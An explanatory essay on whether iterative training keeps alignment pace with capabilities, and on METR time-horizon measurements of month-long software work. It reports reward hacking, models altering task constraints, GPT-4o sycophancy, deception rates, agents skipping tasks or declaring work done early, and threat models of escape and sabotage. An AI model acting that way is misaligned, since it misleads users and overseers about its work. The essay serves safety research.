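# Can iterative improvement of AI capabilities and alignment keep pace beyond human level?

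## What is hill-climbing on capabilities and alignment, and what would keeping pace mean?

Hill-climbing means improving a system by repeatedly making a small change, measuring the result, and keeping the change only if the score rises. The name comes from optimisation, where the method is compared to a walker in fog who reaches high ground by always stepping uphill. Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to improve both capabilities and alignment. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as writing software. Alignment is how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by telling the truth about its own work and not flattering its users. The method has produced large gains in both, but researchers disagree about whether it will continue to do so once models match and surpass skilled people.

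### The loop

Autoresearch, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, is about the simplest existing version of the loop. Haldar's *Meta-Harness* describes how an AI coding agent edits a program that trains a small language model, runs the training, and checks whether a performance metric improved. If it did, the agent keeps the edit; otherwise it goes back to the last good version. Haldar adds that human researchers do the same thing by hand. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, tried autoresearch on a model trained on company data and reported 37 experiments and a 19% performance gain in one night (Fortune, 2026).

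Commercial developers run a bigger and messier version. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Staff test many small adjustments to the training process separately, combine them into one candidate model, and evaluate that candidate before launch. This loop contains a much faster one, reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, the training system rates the answer on a set of reward signals, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The climbing therefore happens at two levels, with the algorithm changing the model to earn more reward and people changing the reward, the data and the training method to get better evaluation results.

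### Climbing on capability: code and tests

Software suits this method because a computer can check the work. Typically, the model receives a code base with a fault and writes a patch, and the computer runs the project's tests. The model gets a reward only if every test passes. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, call this all-or-nothing reward a standard recipe, but it gives a patch that passes nine tests out of ten the same reward as one that passes none. Rewarding the share of tests passed fixes this but creates a new distortion, since one function may have a hundred trivial tests and another a single hard one. Xu and colleagues therefore give more weight to the tests that few patches pass, and recalculate the weights as training goes on. On software benchmarks, their models beat those trained with either simpler reward, so the change is an example of one step in hill-climbing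 on capabilities.

Passing tests is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want, which is good software. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) lists correctness, efficiency, security and readability among the aims that a reward must combine into a single number. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined the proxy on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems. The Decoder reports that METR had four maintainers of three open-source projects review 296 AI-written contributions, and that they would reject roughly half of those that passed the tests. METR does not see this as a fundamental limit on the models, because the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would. But the test score, taken at face value, still overrated the agents. Proxies also become less reliable over time.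 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the same benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that its material had reached the models' training data, and recommends a replacement.

Sometimes a model widens the gap itself by reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, for example by writing the expected answers into a program instead of solving the problem. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, found far more of it on ambiguous problems, whose tests reject some solutions that the problem statement allows. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), rates range from 0% for two Claude models to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The paper also reports that OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero tried to alter a task's constraints in order to succeed at it. Developers can evidently reduce reward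 hacking, since *EvilGenie* also records a decline over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. However, measured rates include only the hacks that the researchers' checks caught.

### Climbing on alignment: sycophancy and deception

The alignment version of the loop is much the same but uses a different score. One example is a score for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations resembling real use, then used that score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the GPT-5 model that replaced it (lower is better). In early measurements on live traffic, sycophancy was 69% less prevalent among free users and 75% less among paying ones. The live figures are more convincing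 because they come from outside the test set.

To train the model against deception, OpenAI gave it tasks it could not complete. It removed network access from coding jobs, broke the search tools, or asked about a missing image, and then rewarded the model for admitting failure. GPT-5 gave deceptive answers less often than o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. The rate fell from 0.47 to 0.17 on the coding tasks, from 0.61 to 0.11 with broken tools, and from 0.87 to 0.09 with missing images.

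Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, describes a similar experience in *Alignment is not solved*. He writes that the company's best overall measure of alignment is an automated audit, in which one AI system tries to provoke the model into misbehaving and another judges the transcript. He calls the measure very imperfect, but Anthropic still used it to guide work that reduced one serious failure, harmful action by a model working as an autonomous agent, to essentially zero on its tests. The fix was to add some example data and new training prompts and change the reward data.

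Here, too, every score is a proxy, and it is usually less reliable than a test suite because the grader is a person or another model that a persuasive answer can fool. The GPT-5 card acknowledges that reinforcement learning can teach a model to trick fallible graders. OpenAI had already had trouble with a weak proxy in April 2025, when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to GPT-4o's reward signals. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that this change, combined with others, weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version validated people's doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. It had done well in offline evaluations and in trials with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update because of the good results.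 It began to withdraw the update within days.

Whether alignment appears to improve also depends on which proxy a developer picks. GPT-5 was less deceptive than o3 on OpenAI's tests, but in one test in Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 reported a false value in 21% of runs when given a strongly worded goal, compared with 1% for o3. On Apollo's other tests, o3 did worse. The usual fix is to broaden the measure. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model, OpenAI reran its deception tests and added tests for two habits it had discovered in GPT-5.1, one of which was using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

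Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, built this kind of breadth into the score. They had AI agents hill-climb, quite literally, on ten alignment failures in small models, with three to five benchmarks for each failure. For every benchmark they computed the share of the possible improvement that a training method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

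A model that starts at 0.6 and reaches 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so a method could not win by doing very well on one test and ignoring the rest. The researchers checked the results on another benchmark that they had hidden from the agents. The best-scoring methods beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark for all ten failures, but when the agents hill-climbed on only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. Hill-climbing on several benchmarks therefore helps a great deal, at least for failures that people already know how to measure.

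### Human level is not one point

"Human level" here means performing as well as a skilled professional on a stated kind of task. The definition specifies the kind of task because models pass people on some tasks years before others. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's plan for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. But they note that AlphaFold, a protein-structure program described in 2021, already far exceeds any person's intuitive grasp of proteins.

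Whether an AI system is above human level depends on the length of the task as well as its subject. Forethought, a research organisation, cites evidence that AI systems beat human experts at some AI research tasks when both had two hours, but that the humans did better with more time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses task length to measure AI ability, on a scale called the time horizon, where a month of human work is a distant point. A model can therefore be far above human level at one task and below it at another, and developers may lose the ability to check its work in some fields while still checking it easily in others.

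### Carlsmith's model and keeping pace

In *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith puts the two climbs on one scale by treating AI capability as a single vertical line. A developer's capability frontier (C) is the most powerful system it has built so far. Its safety range (S) is the most powerful system it knows how to build and use safely. Carlsmith writes that "the main game" is to keep the frontier inside the range. Keeping pace then means that S stays at or above C at every moment as both rise, up to superintelligence.

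The condition depends on the levels of capabilities and alignment, not on how fast each improves. A developer with a wide safety margin can let alignment work lag for a while and still be safe, but one with no margin can't let it lag at all. A developer can also hold back capabilities until it can safely handle more capable systems, which Carlsmith calls capability restraint.

The condition is hard to apply because no benchmark measures S, the safety range. GPT-5's sycophancy score describes only GPT-5, and a developer has to infer how capable systems could become before present methods stopped working. This is why Carlsmith treats risk evaluation as a separate task from making systems safer. Researchers at Anthropic have written that developers should understand alignment well enough to be confident that their process has worked when it seems to have. They thought it unlikely that anyone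 would reach that understanding in time.

Carlsmith acknowledges that the picture leaves out a lot. Capability has many dimensions, and safety comes in degrees. There are also many developers, so one careful company with a comfortable margin does not protect anyone from a careless rival. Someone who thinks AI is safe by default would draw no upper limit on the range.

### Four ways it could go

Either kind of progress might continue past human level or stall near it, which gives four outcomes.

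If capabilities and alignment both keep improving, safety depends on the margin between the capabilities of frontier systems and the level at which alignment methods stop working. Faster capability gains could still carry the frontier past that level, but developers would at least have working tools and some warning. Shah and colleagues make a similar assumption, that capabilities will not make large sudden jumps as computing power and research effort grow, so developers can test their safety methods at each stage and find faulty assumptions as they appear.

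If only capability stalls, the range goes on rising above a frontier that has stopped. No other outcome is as comfortable.

If capabilities and alignment both stalled while the frontier was still inside the range, the situation would be comparatively safe. The models would be roughly as able as the people checking them, who could still read their outputs and would have years to look for better methods. Some risk would remain. Criminals could misuse such models, and Shah and colleagues point out that merely human abilities, run at great scale and speed, might achieve things that people do not. If the frontier had already left the range before the stall, the world would be stuck with a system that nobody knew how to make safe.

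The dangerous outcome is that alignment stalls while capabilities keep improving, so the frontier passes the top of the safety range. Published scores might not reveal this, because developers would keep training against every failure they could detect, and the models would look better each year whether or not they were. The GPT-4o episode was a smaller, harmless-looking example in which the numbers were good but behaviour got worse. It ended quickly because ordinary users could see what was wrong and OpenAI could restore the old model. A developer could avoid the worst case by halting work on stronger models, but only if it recognised the alignment stall in time.

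### The dispute

Those who expect hill-climbing to continue base their case on results so far. Leike finds that simple fixes have steered models very effectively, and he expects developers to adapt their safeguards step by step as models improve. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso argues that alignment has turned out easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks progress has been smooth and that no single new model will give anyone a decisive advantage.

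John Wentworth, in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, agrees that trying things and fixing what breaks works in most technical fields, but concludes that the danger lies almost entirely in the cases where it fails. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, describes one such case in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. A person who can check a transcript knows when something has gone wrong and can iterate from there, but the overseer of a smarter system lacks that ground truth. Leike concedes this, saying that researchers are still working "on easy mode" and that later it would feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at". One side expects iteration to keep working because it has worked so far, while the other holds that it works only as long as people can judge the results and survive the failures.

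## What is a month of software work, and can models do it?

A month of software work is about 167 hours, the time a full-time programmer works in a calendar month. Estimates of how close AI models were to doing this much work in 2026 differ enormously, mostly because they involve different kinds of work. Models seemed to have already passed the one-month mark on some well-specified programming projects, but they still failed about half the time on everyday research tasks at OpenAI that take two to four hours.

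### How METR measures a time horizon

The usual measure is METR's time horizon, which expresses a model's ability as a length of human working time. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR assembled 170 automatically scored tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. A task of about an hour is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a script to do it. One of the eight-hour tasks is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster while keeping all its functions.

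METR then hired professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and timed them attempting the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. David Rein, a METR researcher, explains in Filan's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that this kind of average stops people who take far longer than others from dominating the result. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and METR left out the rest. For 21 tasks, it had no human times and relied on its researchers' estimates.

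Task length is a deliberately narrow measure of difficulty. Filan objects that solving a simple differential equation may take someone who knows how no longer than multiplying two-digit numbers, although the equation is harder in an obvious sense. Rein replies that METR wants to leave expertise out. Models could already answer olympiad mathematics questions that defeat almost everyone, yet they struggled with tasks slightly harder than booking a flight. He thinks task length better captures that weakness, perhaps because it reflects how many actions a task requires.

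The models attempted each task about eight times, and METR counted every attempt as a success or a failure. It then fitted a logistic curve to each model's results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where t is the task's length in human time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half, so h is the model's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve reaches 0.8. In the 2025 paper it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon.

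Finally, METR plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. On the best-fitting line, the horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

### Why a month is the milestone

METR extrapolates to one month for two reasons. The researcher Richard Ngo argued that an AI system that outperformed most knowledgeable people at month-long tasks would also beat them at writing large applications, founding start-ups and making scientific discoveries. New employees also take roughly a month to learn enough about a company to become useful, so a model with that horizon might pick up context on the job as they do. METR could not rule out that such a model would be capable of catastrophic harm, even if it failed half the time.

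Ngo was writing about all intellectual work, but METR's tasks cover only software and research. On those tasks, the long-run trend implied that models would reach a one-month horizon between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The steeper trend of 2024 and 2025 implied 2027 or even late 2026, but that trend was based on only seven models.

### What a horizon does not measure

METR's page for new measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that the hours in a time horizon describe how difficult a task is for people. A 16-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 16 hours. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go. An agent could also run for a week without finishing anything, which would not lengthen its horizon.

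The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, so a model may not have even odds on each one. An agent built on GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, was tested on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded at around a third of them, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Much of the apparent unreliability therefore comes from differences between tasks, and trying again will not help with those the model can't do.

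A model's time horizon is measured in the hours a task would take someone new to the project. When METR tested people on a small set of its own programming issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code, and the AI agents' success rates matched the contractors' times. At those ratios, a contractor's month of work on a code base would take its maintainer 9 to 33 hours. A model with a one-month horizon would therefore replace a month of work by a capable newcomer, which is much less than an experienced team member does in a month.

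Horizons also vary between fields. A later METR note by one of the paper's main authors reports similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen.

### The latest figures

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and found that models' time horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or every 89 days counting only from 2024 (METR, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which reproduces METR's data, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 60.6 hours. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, with a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

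METR gave only a lower bound because the suite was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) counted 19 software engineering tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours, of which Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. Locating the midpoint of a curve requires both failures and successes, and with so few long tasks, one or two odd results can move it by many hours. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

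These sparse data are harder to interpret when models cheat. METR uses language models and keyword searches to look for reward hacks in the runs, and several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them. A model's horizon depends more on those decisions when there are fewer long tasks.

METR published a new measurement in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The updated suite contains much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. But to include longer tasks, METR gave up some of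 the timing that made the original suite convincing, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

### From 16 hours to a month

Going from 16 hours to 167 takes about 3.4 doublings, a factor of about 10.4. The fastest and slowest doubling rates below come from METR's analyses. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months on METR's earlier chart. The dates count from May 2026, when METR added Mythos Preview.

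| Doubling time | Time for 3.4 doublings | One-month horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | March 2027 |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | June 2027 |
| 207 days | 23 months | April 2028 |

The November figure leads to a similar estimate. If the 50% horizon is a 40-hour working week, a month of work is two doublings away, which would take a little over seven months at the newer rate.

These dates are very uncertain. The starting value is a lower bound, so the true dates could be earlier. The interval for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, spans three and a half doublings, which is more than it takes to get from 16 hours to a month.

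The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than their length. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference in speed between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or almost five months of progress if horizons double every four months.

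Even if time horizons grow at a steady rate, some doublings may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the doublings behind the historical rate were relatively easy, and nobody knows whether those between 16 hours and 167 hours will be easy or hard.

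The choice of a 50% success rate matters too. Metavert's table puts the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 70 minutes. Reaching a month from there would take just over seven doublings, or until mid-2028 at four months each. The METR note cautions against reading too much into the 80% figures, because the same two numbers determine the whole curve, so better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon.

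A deeper problem with the endpoint is that most projects that take a person months involve colleagues, while METR's tasks are self-contained. According to the note, there is no right answer to whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager, or could do that person's job with no feedback, because the suite has no tasks in which a model and a person interact.

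### Software projects that tests can guide

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, estimated in spring 2026 that publicly available models had, as of 1 March, a 50% horizon of somewhere between a month and several years on one narrow class of tasks. These are tasks where a computer can check the result easily and reliably, and where the work doesn't require ideas that nobody has published. A typical task is to write a faster program that behaves exactly like an existing one.

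Greenblatt thought the horizon on this work was about 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, up from the factor of four he had previously expected. Opus 4.6's horizon on METR's tasks was 12 hours, and 20 times that is 240 hours, or six working weeks. He thought it plausible that the factor was well above 100. He also thought better software for running the models might raise METR's figures somewhat, but he attributed most of the gap to differences between the tasks.

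His explanation is that the model can keep improving its work on its own, against tests or benchmarks it writes, for as long as someone pays for the computing. A poor decision does little damage because a test fails and the model tries something else. Easy checking also helps during training.

Greenblatt tried this on two large software projects that he has not identified. He spent an hour or two writing down goals, metrics and other guidance, then left a team of AI agents to work almost unaided. By his estimate they did 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project they matched or nearly matched a large commercial program in some respects, but their version had bugs and lacked features. He thought the other might end up impressive but mostly worse than the best open-source program of its type.

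Many of the mistakes would have been obvious to a person who barely knew the project. The agents chose poor priorities and treated the work as finished before attempting any serious improvement, so Greenblatt had to prompt them to continue. His instructions told them to clean up their code, but they still needed reminders, and the code remained poor. When he began building the system, Claude Opus 4.5 regularly skipped large parts of a task. He expected that 15 minutes of human advice a day would be well worth the time.

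The range of 3 to 12 months deserves caution because it is one researcher's estimate of results that nobody else can inspect. But there is other evidence for the general pattern. Cotra, who works at METR, mentions agents that wrote a web browser or a C compiler and ported a very large game, jobs that would take people many weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but they were better than the agents' measured horizons suggested. Even Greenblatt did not think the models were dependable. He forecast that by the end of 2026 they would have a 50% horizon of years to decades on such tasks, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days.

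### One long task or many short ones?

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, doubted that these projects were long tasks in the relevant sense. METR already does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could each take one. Christiano pointed out that much easily checked software work can be divided among people almost as easily.

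He proposed another definition of the horizon, based on an unlimited supply of workers who can each spend at most T hours on a project before a newcomer takes over. The length of the task is the shortest T at which they can still finish it. Debugging a tangled system needs a large T, because each repair makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. Rewriting a program needs a much smaller T if the original and a full set of tests are available. A newcomer can pick a failing test, look up how the original behaves, write the missing part and rerun the tests to check that nothing else broke. Workers can also divide up a search for security flaws by looking in different places and then concentrating on the best leads.

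Christiano guessed that by this measure the models' horizon was more like a few days or a week. He expected that a huge team of such short-term workers would make many mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover and would leave code that was hard to maintain, which is roughly what AI agents do. He thinks the models succeed at these projects mainly because the work is easy to hand over, and only partly because developers can train on it, so he would not expect equally impressive results on work that people can't delegate in small pieces.

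Greenblatt largely agreed, and thought a few days was a reasonable guess under the new definition. But he objected to the unlimited supply of labour. His agents had a budget of between 1% and 100% of what human workers would cost, so he suggested capping the imaginary team at about 100 times the hours the task would normally need. He also argued that a short horizon matters more under Christiano's definition than under METR's. A model that could match a team whose members each stayed for a week might speed up AI research a lot, much more than a model with a one-week horizon in METR's sense. AI agents may also be better than people at working in relays, because they can read a large set of notes quickly and, if they write good ones, little is lost when the next agent takes over.

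Cotra, at METR, raised a similar doubt. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one failing test, but a month-long project often goes faster with a design document, a list of pieces and a few colleagues. She reports that a METR colleague suggested measuring long tasks by how many days a large team would need. For tasks of up to about 20 hours, this measure has nearly matched the time one person would need, but for longer tasks the two could diverge quickly. She doubted that dividing the work would solve everything, because splitting a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs to understand the whole might itself take two months of skilled work.

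### What splitting does to the odds

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the division. Suppose that a model makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate and has a 50% horizon of 16 hours. Its chance of finishing a task of t hours without such a mistake is

P(success) = 2^(−t / 16)

A 160-hour task contains ten 16-hour stretches. The model has a 50% chance of completing each one, so it completes the whole task about once in 1,024 tries.

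If the task is split into twenty steps of eight hours each, the model's chance of success at each step is 2^(−1/2), or about 71%, so a step takes 1.41 tries on average. If a perfect check follows every try and the model repeats each failed step, it will finish the project after an average of about 226 hours' worth of work instead of 160. The same model can then complete a task it would almost certainly have failed in a single attempt, using 1.4 times the original effort plus whatever the checks require.

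The project's success depends heavily on how many faulty steps those checks catch. Suppose they miss one in ten, and any undetected fault ruins the project. About 96% of the steps that pass are then sound, so the chance that all twenty are sound is 44%. If the checks miss half of the faulty steps, that chance drops to about 2%.

The constant failure rate is an assumption, and probably too pessimistic for long tasks. METR's logistic curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale of task length, so a model whose 80% horizon is a tenth of its 50% horizon, as is roughly true of Opus 4.6, should succeed 20% of the time at ten times its 50% horizon. A constant failure rate would give one in 1,024. No suite has had enough reliably timed tasks of that length to show which estimate is closer to the truth. Retrying works only when a different attempt might succeed. If one of the twenty steps is of a kind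 the model always fails, a person has to do that step or find another way to divide the work.

### Checkable work and work that needs judgement

Greenblatt ran much the same set-up on a third project, an AI research task where the agents had to improve something experts had already optimised. He estimated that they made between a few days and a little over a week of progress, compared with 3 to 12 months on the software projects. The agents could measure whether a change had helped, but they were poor at finding good ideas, deciding which to pursue and dividing their effort among them. They spent most of their time on small adjustments.

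AI companies' records support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. Their 50% horizon on this work was still far short of the working week on METR's suite. The agents were also not always better at programming than at other work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

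In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes such figures as proof that METR-style extrapolations badly overstate what models can do. According to Faisal, Naam calculates 80% horizons of about nine minutes for work at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and finds that projections from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. Part of that gap may arise because a company's staff know the code they work on and METR's contractors do not. But even if familiarity accounts for a factor of 5 to 18, some of the gap remains unexplained. Slower progress in judgement is a likely reason for the rest. In the November update, METR's staff reported that none of the evaluations models had designed for them were useful.

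A month of software work can therefore be checkable or depend on judgement, even if the number of hours is the same. In checkable work, each day's output can be compared against a test that existed before the work began, so the model can discard its mistakes and short efforts can add up. In work that needs judgement, someone has to decide what is worth building and whether an unexpected result means anything. A mistake made in the first week may then go unnoticed until the last, after everything since has been built on it. By late 2026 models could do many months of checkable work, at least about half the time and with untidy results, but no measurement put them anywhere near a month of work that needs judgement.

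## Would a model that can do a month of software work be close to dangerous?

METR chose one month as a milestone partly because it could not rule out that a model with that horizon would be capable of catastrophic harm. The worry is based on the abilities a person needs to do a month of work, and on what an AI system with the same abilities could do if it, or somebody controlling it, used them to cause harm. A "dangerous" model here means one that is able to cause serious harm that people would struggle to stop or reverse. Whether it would try is a question of alignment, and even a well-behaved model could be dangerous if someone stole it. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, it tested mainly capabilities, because it thinks the risk of catastrophic loss of control over current models is limited more by what they can do than by their alignment. It expects alignment to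 matter more as capabilities improve.

The argument has four premises:

1. A month of work at a professional standard requires planning, recovery from errors and acting sensibly on incomplete instructions.
2. These skills carry over from software to other goals.
3. They are enough, or nearly enough, for at least one route to serious harm. The main candidates are speeding up AI research, operating and spreading outside human control, sabotaging the developer's work, and large cyberattacks.
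4. Little further progress separates a model with a one-month horizon from that point.

### What a month of work requires

When a programmer finishes a large project after a month alone, an employer can infer that they almost certainly made a plan, noticed when parts of it were failing, and settled questions that the client forgot to answer. The same inference may be less reliable for a model. In Filan's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Barnes, who co-founded METR, says that medical and legal exams are a fairly good guide to how well a person will practise, but a much worse guide for models, because their strengths and weaknesses combine differently. She adds that people have often believed that a task required general intelligence, only for a model to do it some other way.

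Month-long software projects may be another such case, as Christiano's objection to Greenblatt's estimate implies. An agent guided by tests hardly needs judgement to see that a plan is failing, and it has few gaps in its instructions to fill if a finished program shows the correct behaviour. MirrorCode, a benchmark that METR built with the research group Epoch AI, requires agents to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), current agents can complete versions of this task that would take people weeks.

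METR's ordinary tasks have a milder form of the same weakness. David Rein told Filan that one colleague would not call any of them messy, because a program scores the results and the instructions state what to do. In most jobs, working out what to do is a large part of the difficulty. METR rated its tasks for messiness, and Filan points out that the ratings helped predict which tasks models would fail, even after accounting for length. Two tasks that each take a person a month can therefore require very different amounts of planning, and success on the tidier one is weak evidence of success on the other.

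However, nobody has shown that models can't learn these skills. Barnes describes one way to look for a limit, which is to train a model to classify decisions from long projects, such as whether a strategy is promising or whether to give up and start again. If the model couldn't learn to do this, evaluators would have some assurance that it lacked something that long tasks require. Barnes doubts this would happen, since models usually compare well with people once they have a reasonably large set of examples. Still, classifying decisions one at a time is easier than noticing, in the second week of a project, that there is a decision to make. So a month of checkable work is weak evidence that a model can plan and recover by itself, but models may soon learn the skills they lack.

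### Carrying skill over from software

Rein says METR tests mostly software because the threats that concern it most depend on skill in software engineering, cybersecurity and AI research. He adds that a computer can score such work cheaply and that AI companies also concentrate on these fields. He agrees that this focus makes models look more capable in general than they are. But if the companies' training methods are general, he expects that the companies could extend them to other kinds of work fairly easily, perhaps as a normal part of selling their products.

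That reply supports only the claim that the same methods could produce general competence with more training, but the argument assumes that a model good at software already has it. Within a single model, skill at software has carried over poorly to other tasks. In November 2025 METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, another OpenAI model, and noted that agents rarely do as well in messy real settings as on software benchmarks. Earlier agents could solve many hour-long programming problems but made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. An agent working against people who want to stop it would need strategic judgement, stealth and the ability to model adversaries. In spring 2026 METR still found agents significantly weaker at these than at easily checked software projects.

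However, some harmful work is itself software work, so a model's software skills wouldn't need to transfer to another field to be dangerous. METR lists finding security vulnerabilities, along with rewriting programs and making them faster, as work where progress is easy to verify. A model can test whether a suspected flaw lets an attacker in. If models are good only at work that can be checked and divided into parts, that is reassuring about harmful tasks without those features, but it makes vulnerability discovery more worrying. How much a one-month horizon matters therefore depends on the route to harm.

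### Speeding up AI research

In its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR set the level of concern at AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast as they would be with no AI help, or that sets off a rapid "intelligence explosion" in some other way. Agents would have to do nearly everything to reach a factor of ten. If people still spend a fraction r of the original working time on instructions, checking and corrections, then

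speed-up ≤ 1 / r

even if the agents' own work takes no time at all. When r is a quarter, the limit is four. METR expected that reviewing and correcting AI-written code in detail would take more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas, which already rules out a tenfold gain there. A model with a one-month horizon fails half the time on month-long tasks, and someone has to find out which half. Tests can do much of this on checkable work, so r may become very small there, but not on work that needs judgement. Filan makes a related point to Rein: if improving AI requires five abilities, a model with four of them is in a very different position from a model with all five.

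Faster research doesn't directly harm anyone, so Barnes thinks calling it a threat model is something of a category mistake. It matters because other dangerous abilities could follow quickly, both at the company and among anyone who stole its model. Rein worries that a company in this position might gain a great deal of power over others. The company's reasons for thinking its systems are safe might also go out of date while its staff hurried to keep up.

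### A week or a few weeks

Rein told Filan that METR didn't really know the horizon at which this would begin, but he gave a week or a few weeks as a rough heuristic. He said METR would be a lot more concerned at 40 hours, or one working week. It would then be at least plausible that people could efficiently delegate weeks of work to AI systems, which he thought could speed up AI progress quite a bit.

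Rein would have been more confident before METR's trial of developer productivity, which found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source programmers by about 20% on average. The programmers were also bad at judging how much the tools had helped. Models already had time horizons of about an hour on METR's tasks, yet the trial found little or no benefit even on short pieces of work. Rein thinks the two results conflict less than they seem to. But he became less sure how to infer an effect on research from a time horizon, because people may struggle to specify tasks clearly and automatic scoring may overstate the models' abilities.

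In its formal assessments, METR has used horizons more cautiously, to judge when risk is low. It measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, then projected how far OpenAI's models might advance over the next six months. It allowed for uncertainty in both the horizon and its growth rate, and assumed that OpenAI might have had similar models in use for some time before release. Its worst case, taken from near the top of the resulting range, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it thought most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours. METR considered horizons of that length too short for a catastrophe through either AI research or escape from human control. At that level, agents would still probably fail more often than not at jobs such as rebuilding a Flash video game just by interacting with it.

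METR was thus willing to call the risk low below twenty hours, but it did not claim that a model above that level would be dangerous. The projection also assumed no major breakthrough and covered only OpenAI. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which METR tested early in 2026, may already have been above twenty hours.

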